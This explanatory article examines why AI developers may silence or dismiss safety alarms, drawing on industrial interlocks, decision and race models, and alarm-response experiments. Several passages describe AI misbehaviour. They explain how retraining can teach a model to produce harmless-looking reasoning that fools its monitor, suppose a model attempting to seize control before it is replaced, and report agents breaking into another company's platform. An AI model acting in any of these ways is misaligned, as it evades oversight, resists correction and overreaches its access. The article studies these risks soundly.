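# Pressure to silence AI safety alarms, and how safety devices have been defeated in other industries

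## Safety alarms and the ways they are defeated

A safety alarm is a signal that someone should act because something may be dangerous. Power stations, aircraft, hospitals and factories depend on them. Since about 2023, companies that develop artificial intelligence have been building their own, such as tests of whether a new model could help someone make a weapon and software that flags suspicious behaviour by a model while it is working. An alarm does not remove the danger by itself. Somebody has to stop, find the cause and deal with it, which takes time and money, and an AI company that does this may lose its lead over a rival. The push to keep working because of deadlines, costs, targets or rivals is usually called production pressure. In older industries, people under this pressure have switched off, reset or explained away their safety devices, and AI developers face the same choice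 when a warning comes up during development.

### Alarms, interlocks and trips

A household tumble dryer contains the basic kinds of safety devices. A switch keeps the drum from turning while the door is open. This is an interlock, a device that physically or electronically prevents operation while a hazard is present. A heat sensor cuts off the heater if the air gets too hot. This is a trip, an automatic shutdown that occurs when a measurement crosses a limit. Some dryers also have an alarm, a light that comes on when the lint filter needs cleaning, because lint can catch fire. The alarm only works if the owner responds by cleaning the filter.

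The trip also depends on people. After the dryer has cooled, somebody presses a reset button and may or may not clear the lint first.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, similarly defines an interlock as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally while a guard is open. Refineries and chemical plants define an alarm more strictly than everyday speech does. According to *Alarm Management*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida, an alarm must use a sound or a visible sign to indicate a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. It must be directed at the operator, not at an engineer or manager who wants the information for other purposes. Under this definition, a limit that only writes a line in a log is not an alarm.

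By that standard, some of what AI companies produce is not an alarm either. A worrying test score in a report is closer to the line in the log if nobody has to act on it.

### How companies build and watch AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, describes how companies make them. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other data through the model, which gradually picks up the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model, in part by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises those it doesn't. Developers typically alternate between training and evaluation until the results meet their specification. The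 company may then use the model for its own projects (internal use) and offer it to customers or the public (release). Outsiders know especially little about internal use. Developing a leading system from scratch takes resources that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a halt partway through can be expensive.

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, to pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

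Developers look for danger in AI systems partly through capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes an ideal test for weapons advice, in which people with no expertise would be given basic equipment and the AI model, told to make and release a biological weapon, and compared with a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so a developer can instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive, or just ask the model questions about biology, which was the most common approach when Karnofsky wrote.

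A model that does badly on inexpensive tests, such as biology questions, would probably make a poor weapons adviser. A good score is much weaker evidence that it would make a capable one, because answering questions is very different from guiding a novice through the whole job. A model may also look harmless because the testers failed to draw out its full ability, or dangerous because it had memorised similar questions. So when an evaluation raises an alarm, there is nearly always some reason to dispute it, and a developer in a hurry can do so in good faith.

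The other main device is the monitor, a program that watches an AI system and flags suspect behaviour. The monitor is often an AI model itself. It may watch a training run or an agent at work, and some monitors read the chain of thought. A monitor works as an alarm if it sends the flag to an engineer, and as a trip if it halts the agent automatically. The nearest thing to an interlock is the sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps an agent from acting directly on the outside world.

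### Tripwires and if-then commitments

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed automatic shutdowns for AI, which he called tripwires. A tripwire tests the system, perhaps secretly, and shuts it down at signs of danger. A summary of the chapter by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists three types. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to break out of confinement, such as by sending radio signals. Ability tripwires react when regular testing shows that the system is improving too fast or nearing a dangerous level of skill. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for changes, for example in how it represents its own goals. Bostrom also suggested bait, such as a fake internet socket that triggers a shutdown if the system tries to connect to it.

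Bostrom did not expect tripwires to contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way around anything people had designed. Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on his book, *Superintelligence 13* (2014), add that a tripwire seems only to stall such a system, and that a less careful developer may overtake the one who stopped. Even with a less capable system, a tripwire can work perfectly and make nobody safer, because the people in charge decide what happens after it fires. If they are impatient, they may restart the system or make a small change so that the tripwire doesn't fire next time.

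A later argument is that the problem starts when people interpret the warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even in their own minds, and that experts will therefore never agree on what any single observation means. "Never" is a strong claim, and a motive is weaker evidence than a record of what developers have done. But the motive is real enough, and it can distort developers' judgment without anyone lying.

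Since 2023 the word "tripwire" has gained a second meaning. The *Tripwire* entry on LessWrong, a web forum with much discussion of AI risk, uses the word only for an automatic shutdown. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) uses it for a capability that could pose a serious catastrophic risk and so calls for strong, possibly costly precautions. This second kind of tripwire leaves more to people, who must judge whether the model has the capability and then act on that judgement.

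The promise to act is an if-then commitment, in which a developer agrees in advance to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or danger appears. In Karnofsky's general form, if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until precautions Y are in place. Suppose a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release it only in a form from which a determined user could not extract such help, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can do neither, it should not even keep the model. As *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out, such a commitment settles who acts and how without requiring anyone to predict when the danger will arrive. People who disagree about the timing can still agree on the rule.

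An if-then commitment resembles the switch on the dryer door because operation has to wait until the hazard is under control. Unlike the switch, which works automatically, the commitment works only if the company keeps it. Careful developers also leave a buffer by starting the precautions when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it has clearly arrived. This is sensible, but it means the alarm goes off while somebody can still truthfully say that the model is not dangerous yet. Vague wording leaves more room to dispute the alarm, and Karnofsky found that the companies' early tripwires, with phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", left a lot open about how to test for them.

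*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a case in which the arrangement worked. In April 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a computer network, and the model completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" under its safety framework, added safeguards and set up a restricted access programme. That same month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, but no protocol in Anthropic's framework took effect because the framework had no threshold for cyber ability. Anthropic could still take precautions, but it had not committed in advance to doing so.

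### Eight ways to defeat an alarm

Defeating a safety device means making it ineffective in any way, whether or not the rules allow it. The ISO standard uses the word more narrowly, for foreseeable acts that disable or bypass an interlock by hand or with readily available objects, such as coins, adhesive tape, string, wire and uncontrolled spare keys. People can defeat an alarm in more ways than a door switch, because they can interfere with its sensor, its limit, its signal, the person who responds or the rule about the response.

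- Disconnect it: a tenant takes the battery out of a smoke alarm that keeps going off during cooking.
- Inhibit its output: a repairer joins the two terminals of a dryer's heat sensor with a piece of wire, so that the heater stays on however hot the drum gets.
- Raise its threshold: a developer increases the test score at which a model counts as dangerous.
- Acknowledge it and carry on: a launch team notes a bad test result in the file and releases the model on schedule.
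- Reset and resume: engineers restart a training run that a monitor had paused, without finding out why it paused.
- Rewrite the test: a developer replaces the questions that a model answered too well.
- Retrain the system until it stops setting the alarm off: a developer penalises a model for suspicious-looking reasoning until the monitor has nothing left to flag.
- Change the rule that says what the alarm requires: a policy under which a certain score meant "no release" now says that it means "further review".

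The wire across the heat sensor is a bypass, which means someone leaves the device in place but blocks its signal or routes around it. A bypass can be hard to spot because the sensor is still there and may work perfectly.

Some of these ways of defeating an alarm are ordinary functions of the alarm system. The OPC Foundation's *Terms and definitions*, part of a standard for industrial software, defines acknowledging an alarm as confirming that one has recognised it. Acknowledging the alarm does not fix the fault. A companion list, the OPC Foundation's *Terms*, includes a simple alarm that goes off when a measurement passes a set value. Anyone with permission to edit that value can silence the alarm by entering a higher number. Plants need both functions because operators have to keep track of which alarms they have seen and engineers have to correct badly chosen limits. A record that somebody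 acknowledged an alarm or changed its limit therefore does not show whether they had a good reason.

Retraining can teach a model to misbehave without triggering its monitor. Older machinery has no real counterpart to this, since a dryer, for example, cannot learn to overheat without warming its sensor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, monitoring chains of thought is an effective way to spot flaws in a model's reasoning, but such monitors can be unreliable, and a model that learns to produce harmless-looking reasoning may learn to mislead. Developers also use retraining to fix genuine faults. When the flags stop after another round of training, the developer may have removed the bad behaviour or only the signs of it, and counting flags will not show which.

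Changing the rules is the hardest way of defeating a safety alarm to recognise, because everyone is following the rules afterwards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks and found that, of the changes it traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. These changes were not necessarily responses to particular alarms.

### Legitimate overrides

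People sometimes have good reason to silence a safety device. A technician testing a trip may have to bypass it for an hour. Plants handle this with a maintenance bypass, a procedure in which a permit names the device and sets a time limit, and some other protection, such as a person with a thermometer, takes its place. It is also reasonable to silence a false alarm once someone has established that the danger it signals is absent.

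Permission alone does not make an override legitimate. A manager can sign a permit for a bypass that leaves a machine with no protection, and an AI company can give itself permission by rewriting its policy. A better test is whether other protection covered the danger in the meantime, or whether somebody showed that there was no danger before work resumed. Checking the filter may be enough to show this for a dryer, but it is harder to show for an AI model. If a developer says that the model had merely memorised the test questions, outsiders cannot tell from the claim alone whether the developer checked this carefully or only hopes it is true.

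### Operators, managers and designers

The operator is usually the person who tapes down the switch, and the easiest to blame. But a manager may have ordered the defeat, or seen the tape and said nothing. SHP Online, a British trade publication for safety professionals, reported that in the experience of the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, such practices often recur within the same organisations. This suggests that the problem goes beyond a few reckless individuals, but it does not prove that managers are at fault, since a firm that keeps the same awkward machines would show the same pattern. When managers let a defeat pass and nothing bad happens, it tends to become routine. Normalisation of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, is the process by which a group comes to treat a repeated departure from its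 own safety standard as acceptable.

A safety device's design may also give people a reason to defeat it. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015), from the German statutory accident insurers, traces the incentive to designs that obstruct people's work. ISO (2007), in an amendment to an earlier edition of its interlock standard, advised designers to remove foreseeable reasons for defeating a device, for instance by giving the machine an operating mode for every task people will need to do on it. An operator who can clean the rollers safely at low speed has less reason to defeat the interlock with tape. Alarm systems can create a similar incentive. In an alarm flood, signals arrive faster than the operator can deal with them, and acknowledging them unread may be the only way to keep up.

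In an AI company, the operator might be an engineer who watches a training run, the manager might be an executive with a launch date to meet, and the designer might be the team that wrote the evaluation. All three often work for the same employer, which usually also writes the rule for what must be done when the alarm goes off.

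## Models of the choice between stopping and carrying on

A developer may carry on after an alarm without being reckless or dishonest. When danger is rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good, and the people who receive them find that stopping was usually unnecessary. Simple arithmetic shows when stopping is still worthwhile, and models of competition show why a developer may carry on even then.

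### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 1 training run in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of dangerous runs and 2% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are dangerous, and 95 of those set off the alarm. Of the 99,900 safe runs, 1,998 also set it off. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are real.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If p is the share of runs that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the chance P that a run is dangerous, given an alarm, is

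P = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The developer has still learned a lot, because the chance of danger is now about 45 times what it was before the alarm. If the monitor raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000.

To decide whether to stop, the developer also needs to know what is at stake. Let C be the cost of stopping and H the harm that a dangerous run would do if it continued. Carrying on has an expected harm of P × H, so the developer should stop if

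P × H > C

With P at 4.5%, this means the developer should stop if the harm would be more than about 22 times the cost of halting. If a halt costs $10 million, the developer should stop for a possible harm of $300 million and carry on for one of $100 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses similar logic to argue that companies should set their limits for misuse by expected harm.

The weak point is p, the share of AI training runs that are dangerous, because nobody knows what it is. A manager who thinks it is 1 in 100 will calculate that an alarm is real 32% of the time, and should stop if the harm exceeds about 3 times the cost of stopping. Another manager with the same monitor who thinks it is 1 in 10,000 will correctly calculate 0.5%, and should stop only if the harm is more than 200 times the cost. Someone who badly wants to carry on can justify it by choosing a low p, perhaps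 without noticing.

The rule also omits the less disruptive option of pausing briefly to run a second test. If that test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, a second alarm raises the estimated chance of danger from 4.5% to 69%, while a clear result lowers it to about 0.2%. Repeating the same test may not help, since it can go wrong in the same way twice.

### When other people bear the harm

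Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, and strangers the rest. A developer that counts only its own losses will stop if P × H/10 > C, which means the harm must be more than about 220 times the cost of stopping. For the $10 million halt, the threshold rises from about $220 million to $2.2 billion. If the harm is between those figures, the developer gains by carrying on while everyone taken together loses, even if the developer judges the danger accurately.

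Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing AI companies that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the hazard their speed adds. In an illustrative calculation, the period of rapid AI progress lasts 18 months when three companies race and 69 months under a common rule on research. One company's restraint does not slow the race in this model, because each of its rivals still gains as much from speeding up. The exact durations depend on Gan's inputs, but the finding that racing shortens the period follows from the split between private gain and shared harm.

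The stopping rule also assumes that stopping removes the danger. If a rival would soon build the same system anyway, stopping may prevent only half the expected harm. Stopping is then justified only if the harm is at least 44 times the cost of stopping, even for a developer that counts everyone's losses.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

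A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other important number, µ, is small when the teams are nearly equal in skill and can gain a lot by cutting precautions, and large when skill mostly decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won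 anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en).

The reasoning for the other cases is similar. In the table, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the leader's margin over the second-best team.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
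| Its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e, for the winner | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] |

These formulas hold while µ is fairly small. Safety cannot go above 1, so Armstrong and colleagues give separate formulas for larger values. Putting some numbers into both sets gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity, µ | No capabilities known | Own known | All known |
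|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. For example, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding teams lowers each one's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by being careless. An exception occurs when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

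In this model, enmity always adds to the danger, and teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. If everyone's capability is public and enmity is at its maximum, the leader's level of safety can be no higher than its lead, which is almost zero in a close race, because a rival taking no precautions would overtake it. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the model's other values, as the last two rows show.

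This race model does not include alarms, but silencing one is an obvious way for a team to lower s. The finding about information concerns information about who is ahead, so it does not justify keeping quiet about hazards.

The 2013 result also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck, so a weaker competitor sometimes wins. In this model, public information about capabilities is less risky than private information, except when a small lead almost decides the race. Competitors who learn they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, and this outweighs the danger of a close race. A regulator who took the 2013 result as a reason for secrecy could therefore increase the risk.

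### Stopping when a rival might not

In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to seeing a rival stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond in this way. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop permanently, and the risk of disaster depends on the firm that is further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

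When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, and both know that they are both rational, they stop by a definite point. If news is slow or unreliable, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to notice in time, and both may carry on until disaster occurs.

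The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. When each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other would never stop, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end, depending on what each expects the other to do. Better monitoring can do harm at first, because a firm that can quickly check on its rival is tempted to wait for the rival to stop before stopping itself.

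AI executives have described their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. By that summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace of AI development, arguing that no company could risk slowing down alone. These statements fit the model, but a company that had no wish to slow down could also use them to justify carrying on.

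The models' results depend on the payoffs they assume. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to pause. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them wait too long, because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiment. Whether a developer will ignore an alarm therefore depends on how much it gains by being first and how much of the harm from a disaster it would suffer itself, as well as on competition.

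### Why a rival may distrust a warning

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines why one AI company's warning to another may fail even if both would stop for a real danger. In the model, two competing companies each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

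The paper calls one result a hysteresis trap. In physics, hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past, so a force strong enough to hold it in one state may be too weak to return it there once it has left. In the model, both companies fear losing their position in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for taking action. Even compelling warnings then fail to bring about joint action, and the alarm is defeated without anyone tampering with it.

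The other result is that a company can destroy trust in everything it shares if it selects its most alarming evidence to make the danger look worse. A rival has reason to suspect exaggeration, because a warning that persuades the rival to slow down also helps the company that sent it.

Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests on a safe model, each with a 2% false alarm rate. There is a 33% chance that at least one goes off. If the company publishes only alarming results, a rival that knows this should give them little weight, even though a model that sets off an alarm may still be dangerous. If 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous, an alarm from a single pre-announced test with a 95% detection rate would raise the chance of danger from 0.1% to 4.5%. An alarm selected from 20 tests would raise it to only about 0.3%, even if a dangerous model always failed at least one of them.

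According to the ICML paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. This is a problem for the leading company, which will probably see a new danger first, while its rivals still can't check. The result depends on the sender benefiting from the warning. A company that stopped its own work first would have less to gain by exaggerating, so it would be easier to believe.

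Even a warning that everybody believes can backfire. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that publishes verified evidence of a dangerous capability so that others can defend themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. Advanced companies find such dangers more often, so a rival that sees the warning also learns that the company may be ahead. The rival may then speed up to catch it. Companies with a valuable lead therefore have more reason to keep quiet. In Ding's worked example, 18% of the advanced companies that find a danger report it, compared with 28% of the less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

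The warnings still slightly reduce the risk of an accident in that example. Without an outside reward for reporting, warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because a company will accept the burden of issuing one only if the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A large enough subsidy for reporting removes this safeguard, and warnings can then add to the risk. Ding found that a confidential channel to the people who can repair the software was a better remedy. In the example, the chance that a rival would speed up after a public warning fell from 61% to 8% when such a channel was added.

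All this assumes the rival thinks it can still catch up. If the sender's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival.

Ding gives a case from April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A rival thus read a warning as a sales pitch, which is roughly what the ICML paper predicts. Ding says the public record cannot establish whether the announcement also made OpenAI hurry.

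### Drift towards the boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that many organisations reach disaster without anyone making a decision, as somebody does in all of these models. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

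People constantly try small changes in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers favour changes that save money, which keeps the firm away from bankruptcy, and workers favour changes that save effort. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary, even if nobody wants this or knows about it.

Extra layers of protection help, but they also hide the drift. If a sandbox, a monitor and a human reviewer all guard against the same AI agent, an engineer who stops reading the monitor's flags will see nothing go wrong, because the sandbox still contains the agent. The team in charge of the sandbox may meanwhile loosen its restrictions, knowing there is a monitor. Rasmussen traced a similar pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where people in different parts of the business separately made decisions about loading, passenger numbers,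 docking and schedules, and each saw only their own part.

Frequent false alarms contribute to the drift. Suppose a team ignores 20 alarms in a row, each with a 4.5% chance of being real. There is a 40% chance that all 20 were false. If a dangerous run causes visible harm only one time in ten, there is a 91% chance that the team sees no harm. A team that sees no harm will have what looks like solid evidence that it can safely ignore the alarm, which contributes to the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described.

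Rasmussen had doubts about two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People may use up a wider margin by working closer to the new limit, and a campaign counters the drift only while it lasts. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. For an AI developer, this could mean keeping a running record of how often staff raise a monitor's limit and how many of its flags they leave unread.

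The account has no equations, and its space has no units, so it cannot predict how fast a particular organisation will drift. Much of its evidence came from accidents, such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Firms that drifted and then corrected themselves might be common, but they would not appear in accident reports.

Nearly all of these models can explain why a developer dismisses an alarm and carries on. The managers may have honestly put the danger at 0.5%, or put it at 32% and left out the harm to other people. They may have feared a rival or suspected a trick. Or the limit may have risen so gradually that nobody remembers deciding to raise it. No model can show which of these happened, or how often developers dismiss alarms, because its builder chooses the losses and motives before calculating anything. Finding out requires evidence of what people believed and checked at the time.

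### Why early warnings may be dismissed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more pessimistic argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument would apply even to a developer with no rivals, and is roughly as follows.

1. Early signs of danger will be weak. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence, meaning an ability far beyond any human's, does not destroy a tenth of the planet. There may be no unmistakable sign while AI systems are still too limited to do great harm.
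2. People can explain a weak sign away. Perhaps the AI was playing a role, or the test was artificial.
3. Once people have dismissed a warning, it is harder to raise again.
4. Developers who do take a warning seriously lack a theory that would tell them what it means or how to remove the cause.
5. Trial and error will not supply the theory in time, because the first failure with a superintelligence would be the last.

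They conclude that nobody should wait for a clearer warning, and that the world should halt the development of superintelligence now.

They call the third step *The Lemoine Effect*, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it given the technology at the time. By the time the technology improves, people have learned not to take that concern seriously.

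Yudkowsky and Soares say this of "all alarms over AI technology", which is far more than a handful of examples can support. But the mechanism is plausible. If danger is present in 1 run in 1,000, people are usually right to think that an alarm is false. If AI improves until danger is present in 1 run in 20, the base-rate formula implies that 71% of the alarms from the same monitor, with the same error rates, will be true. People who still dismiss them are using an outdated base rate, which they could correct by estimating it again for each new generation of models.

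The argument about theory rests on comparisons with older engineering. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace it to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares AI companies instead to the Titan submersible's operator, which had hull sensors but no reliable way to tell which readings meant danger. When an AI misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares say, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

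A good reply is that people can act on a warning before they understand it. A family can leave the house when the smoke alarm sounds without knowing what is burning. The stopping rule requires only a rough probability, and even 4.5% is enough if the possible harm is great. Hospitals, armies and intelligence services routinely act on partial signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* takes this approach to AI, with seven indicators to watch for, such as a gradual weakening of a model's safe behaviour over repeated rounds of deployment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this reply. They write that the world can act on ordinary warnings immediately, and the halt they recommend does not require a theory of AI.

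*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the signs will stay so faint. It points out that developers replace their models often and that the models are very good at some things and bad at others. A model that expected to be replaced might make a clumsy attempt to seize control before it was able to succeed. Such an attempt would be hard to ignore, although a capable model might wait until it could succeed.

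Developers do sometimes stop. Axios reported that, according to Altman, OpenAI had to pause its model training in July 2026 because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had described humanity's response to warnings up to then as "a collective shrug". The pause went further than that, but it was a response to a real break-in at another company, a much clearer signal than the ambiguous laboratory results that their argument is mainly about.

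The lack of a theory matters most when a developer wants to restart. A developer can stop on suspicion alone, but restarting safely requires showing that the danger has gone, which is hard without knowing what caused the alarm. Suppose the halt costs $10 million a week and nobody can say when the cause will be found. The cost of waiting will eventually exceed any expected harm short of a catastrophe. The developer can then use the stopping rule to justify resetting and resuming, even though nobody has learned more about the danger.

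## Experiments on false alarms, deadlines and competition

Nobody knows what share of AI training runs are dangerous, but in an experiment, researchers can set how many alarms are true and observe how people respond. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades, mostly with students in simulated control rooms or cockpits.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that has often been false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it by threatening volunteers with a shock. Three warnings, A, B and C, came before the shock, and the volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz wanted to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on behaviour. A person may stop fearing an alarm and still respond to it. He went on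 to vary how long people had to decide.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate they expected the alarms to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% followed an all-or-none strategy. Bliss's doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), reports the same result in almost the same words and describes the set-up. Alarms went off while 138 students worked on other tasks, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. More urgent alarms and harder tasks also changed people's responses, but only modestly.

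People do this with more than alarms. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe a general tendency to spread choices between uncertain options, even when this lowers the total reward.

Suppose that 25% of alarms are true and nobody can tell which. A person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. A person who responds to a quarter of them, chosen at random, is right only 62.5% of the time. Matching does even worse when a miss is very costly. If a missed danger costs 100 times as much as a needless response, 100 alarms have these average costs:

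| Policy | Dangers missed | Needless responses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to every alarm | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Respond to a random quarter | 19 | 19 | 1,894 |
| Ignore every alarm | 25 | 0 | 2,500 |

Matching always falls between the two consistent policies, so it can never beat the better one. In this example, responding to every alarm is best whenever a miss is more than three times as bad as a needless response. If an AI company used matching with a monitor whose alarms were right 4.5% of the time, as in the earlier base-rate example, it would respond to about 1 alarm in 22 and allow more than 95% of the dangerous runs the monitor had caught to continue.

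### When people can check the alarm

Matching makes sense only as a way of guessing, and people guess less when they can check for themselves. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system caught 80% of bad containers and raised a false alarm for 40% of good ones. The experimenters varied the share of bad containers so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Each student worked at one of these levels, practised with feedback and then received the exact figures. Students earned two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a fault or made a needless correction.

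In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. When only 10% of alarms were true, they ended up responding to about 16% of all alarms. When at least 70% were true, they responded to almost all. Most individuals were not probability matching, although the averages look as if they were. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all. Matching may have been rarer than in Bliss's experiment because these students knew exactly how reliable their alarm was.

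People who ignored an alarm that was usually false were behaving sensibly, because missing a real problem was as bad for them as responding to a false alarm. The cry-wolf effect becomes an error of judgement when a miss would be far worse than a false alarm and people still treat the two as equal.

In the second experiment, with 80 students, Manzey and colleagues added a button that revealed the container's true condition. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do sums. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, no student ignored more than 90% of them. Most students checked, and they made the right decision after 98% of alarms. Checking reduced their output. Students whose alarms were true half the time or less averaged about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

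The third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, which reduced checking only slightly. The fourth gave another 60 students an extra task to do at the same time, and this had a larger effect. When 90% of alarms were false, students ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 students at that level ignored more than 90%. Students could still press the button to check an alarm, but they had less time to do so. Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to testing a deadline, and it suggests that giving people a way to check an alarm is of limited use if their workload discourages them from using it.

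An AI developer has no such button and can only run more tests, which may also be wrong. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm when nobody can check it and a miss would be disastrous. Airlines already require this of their pilots for collision-avoidance alerts.

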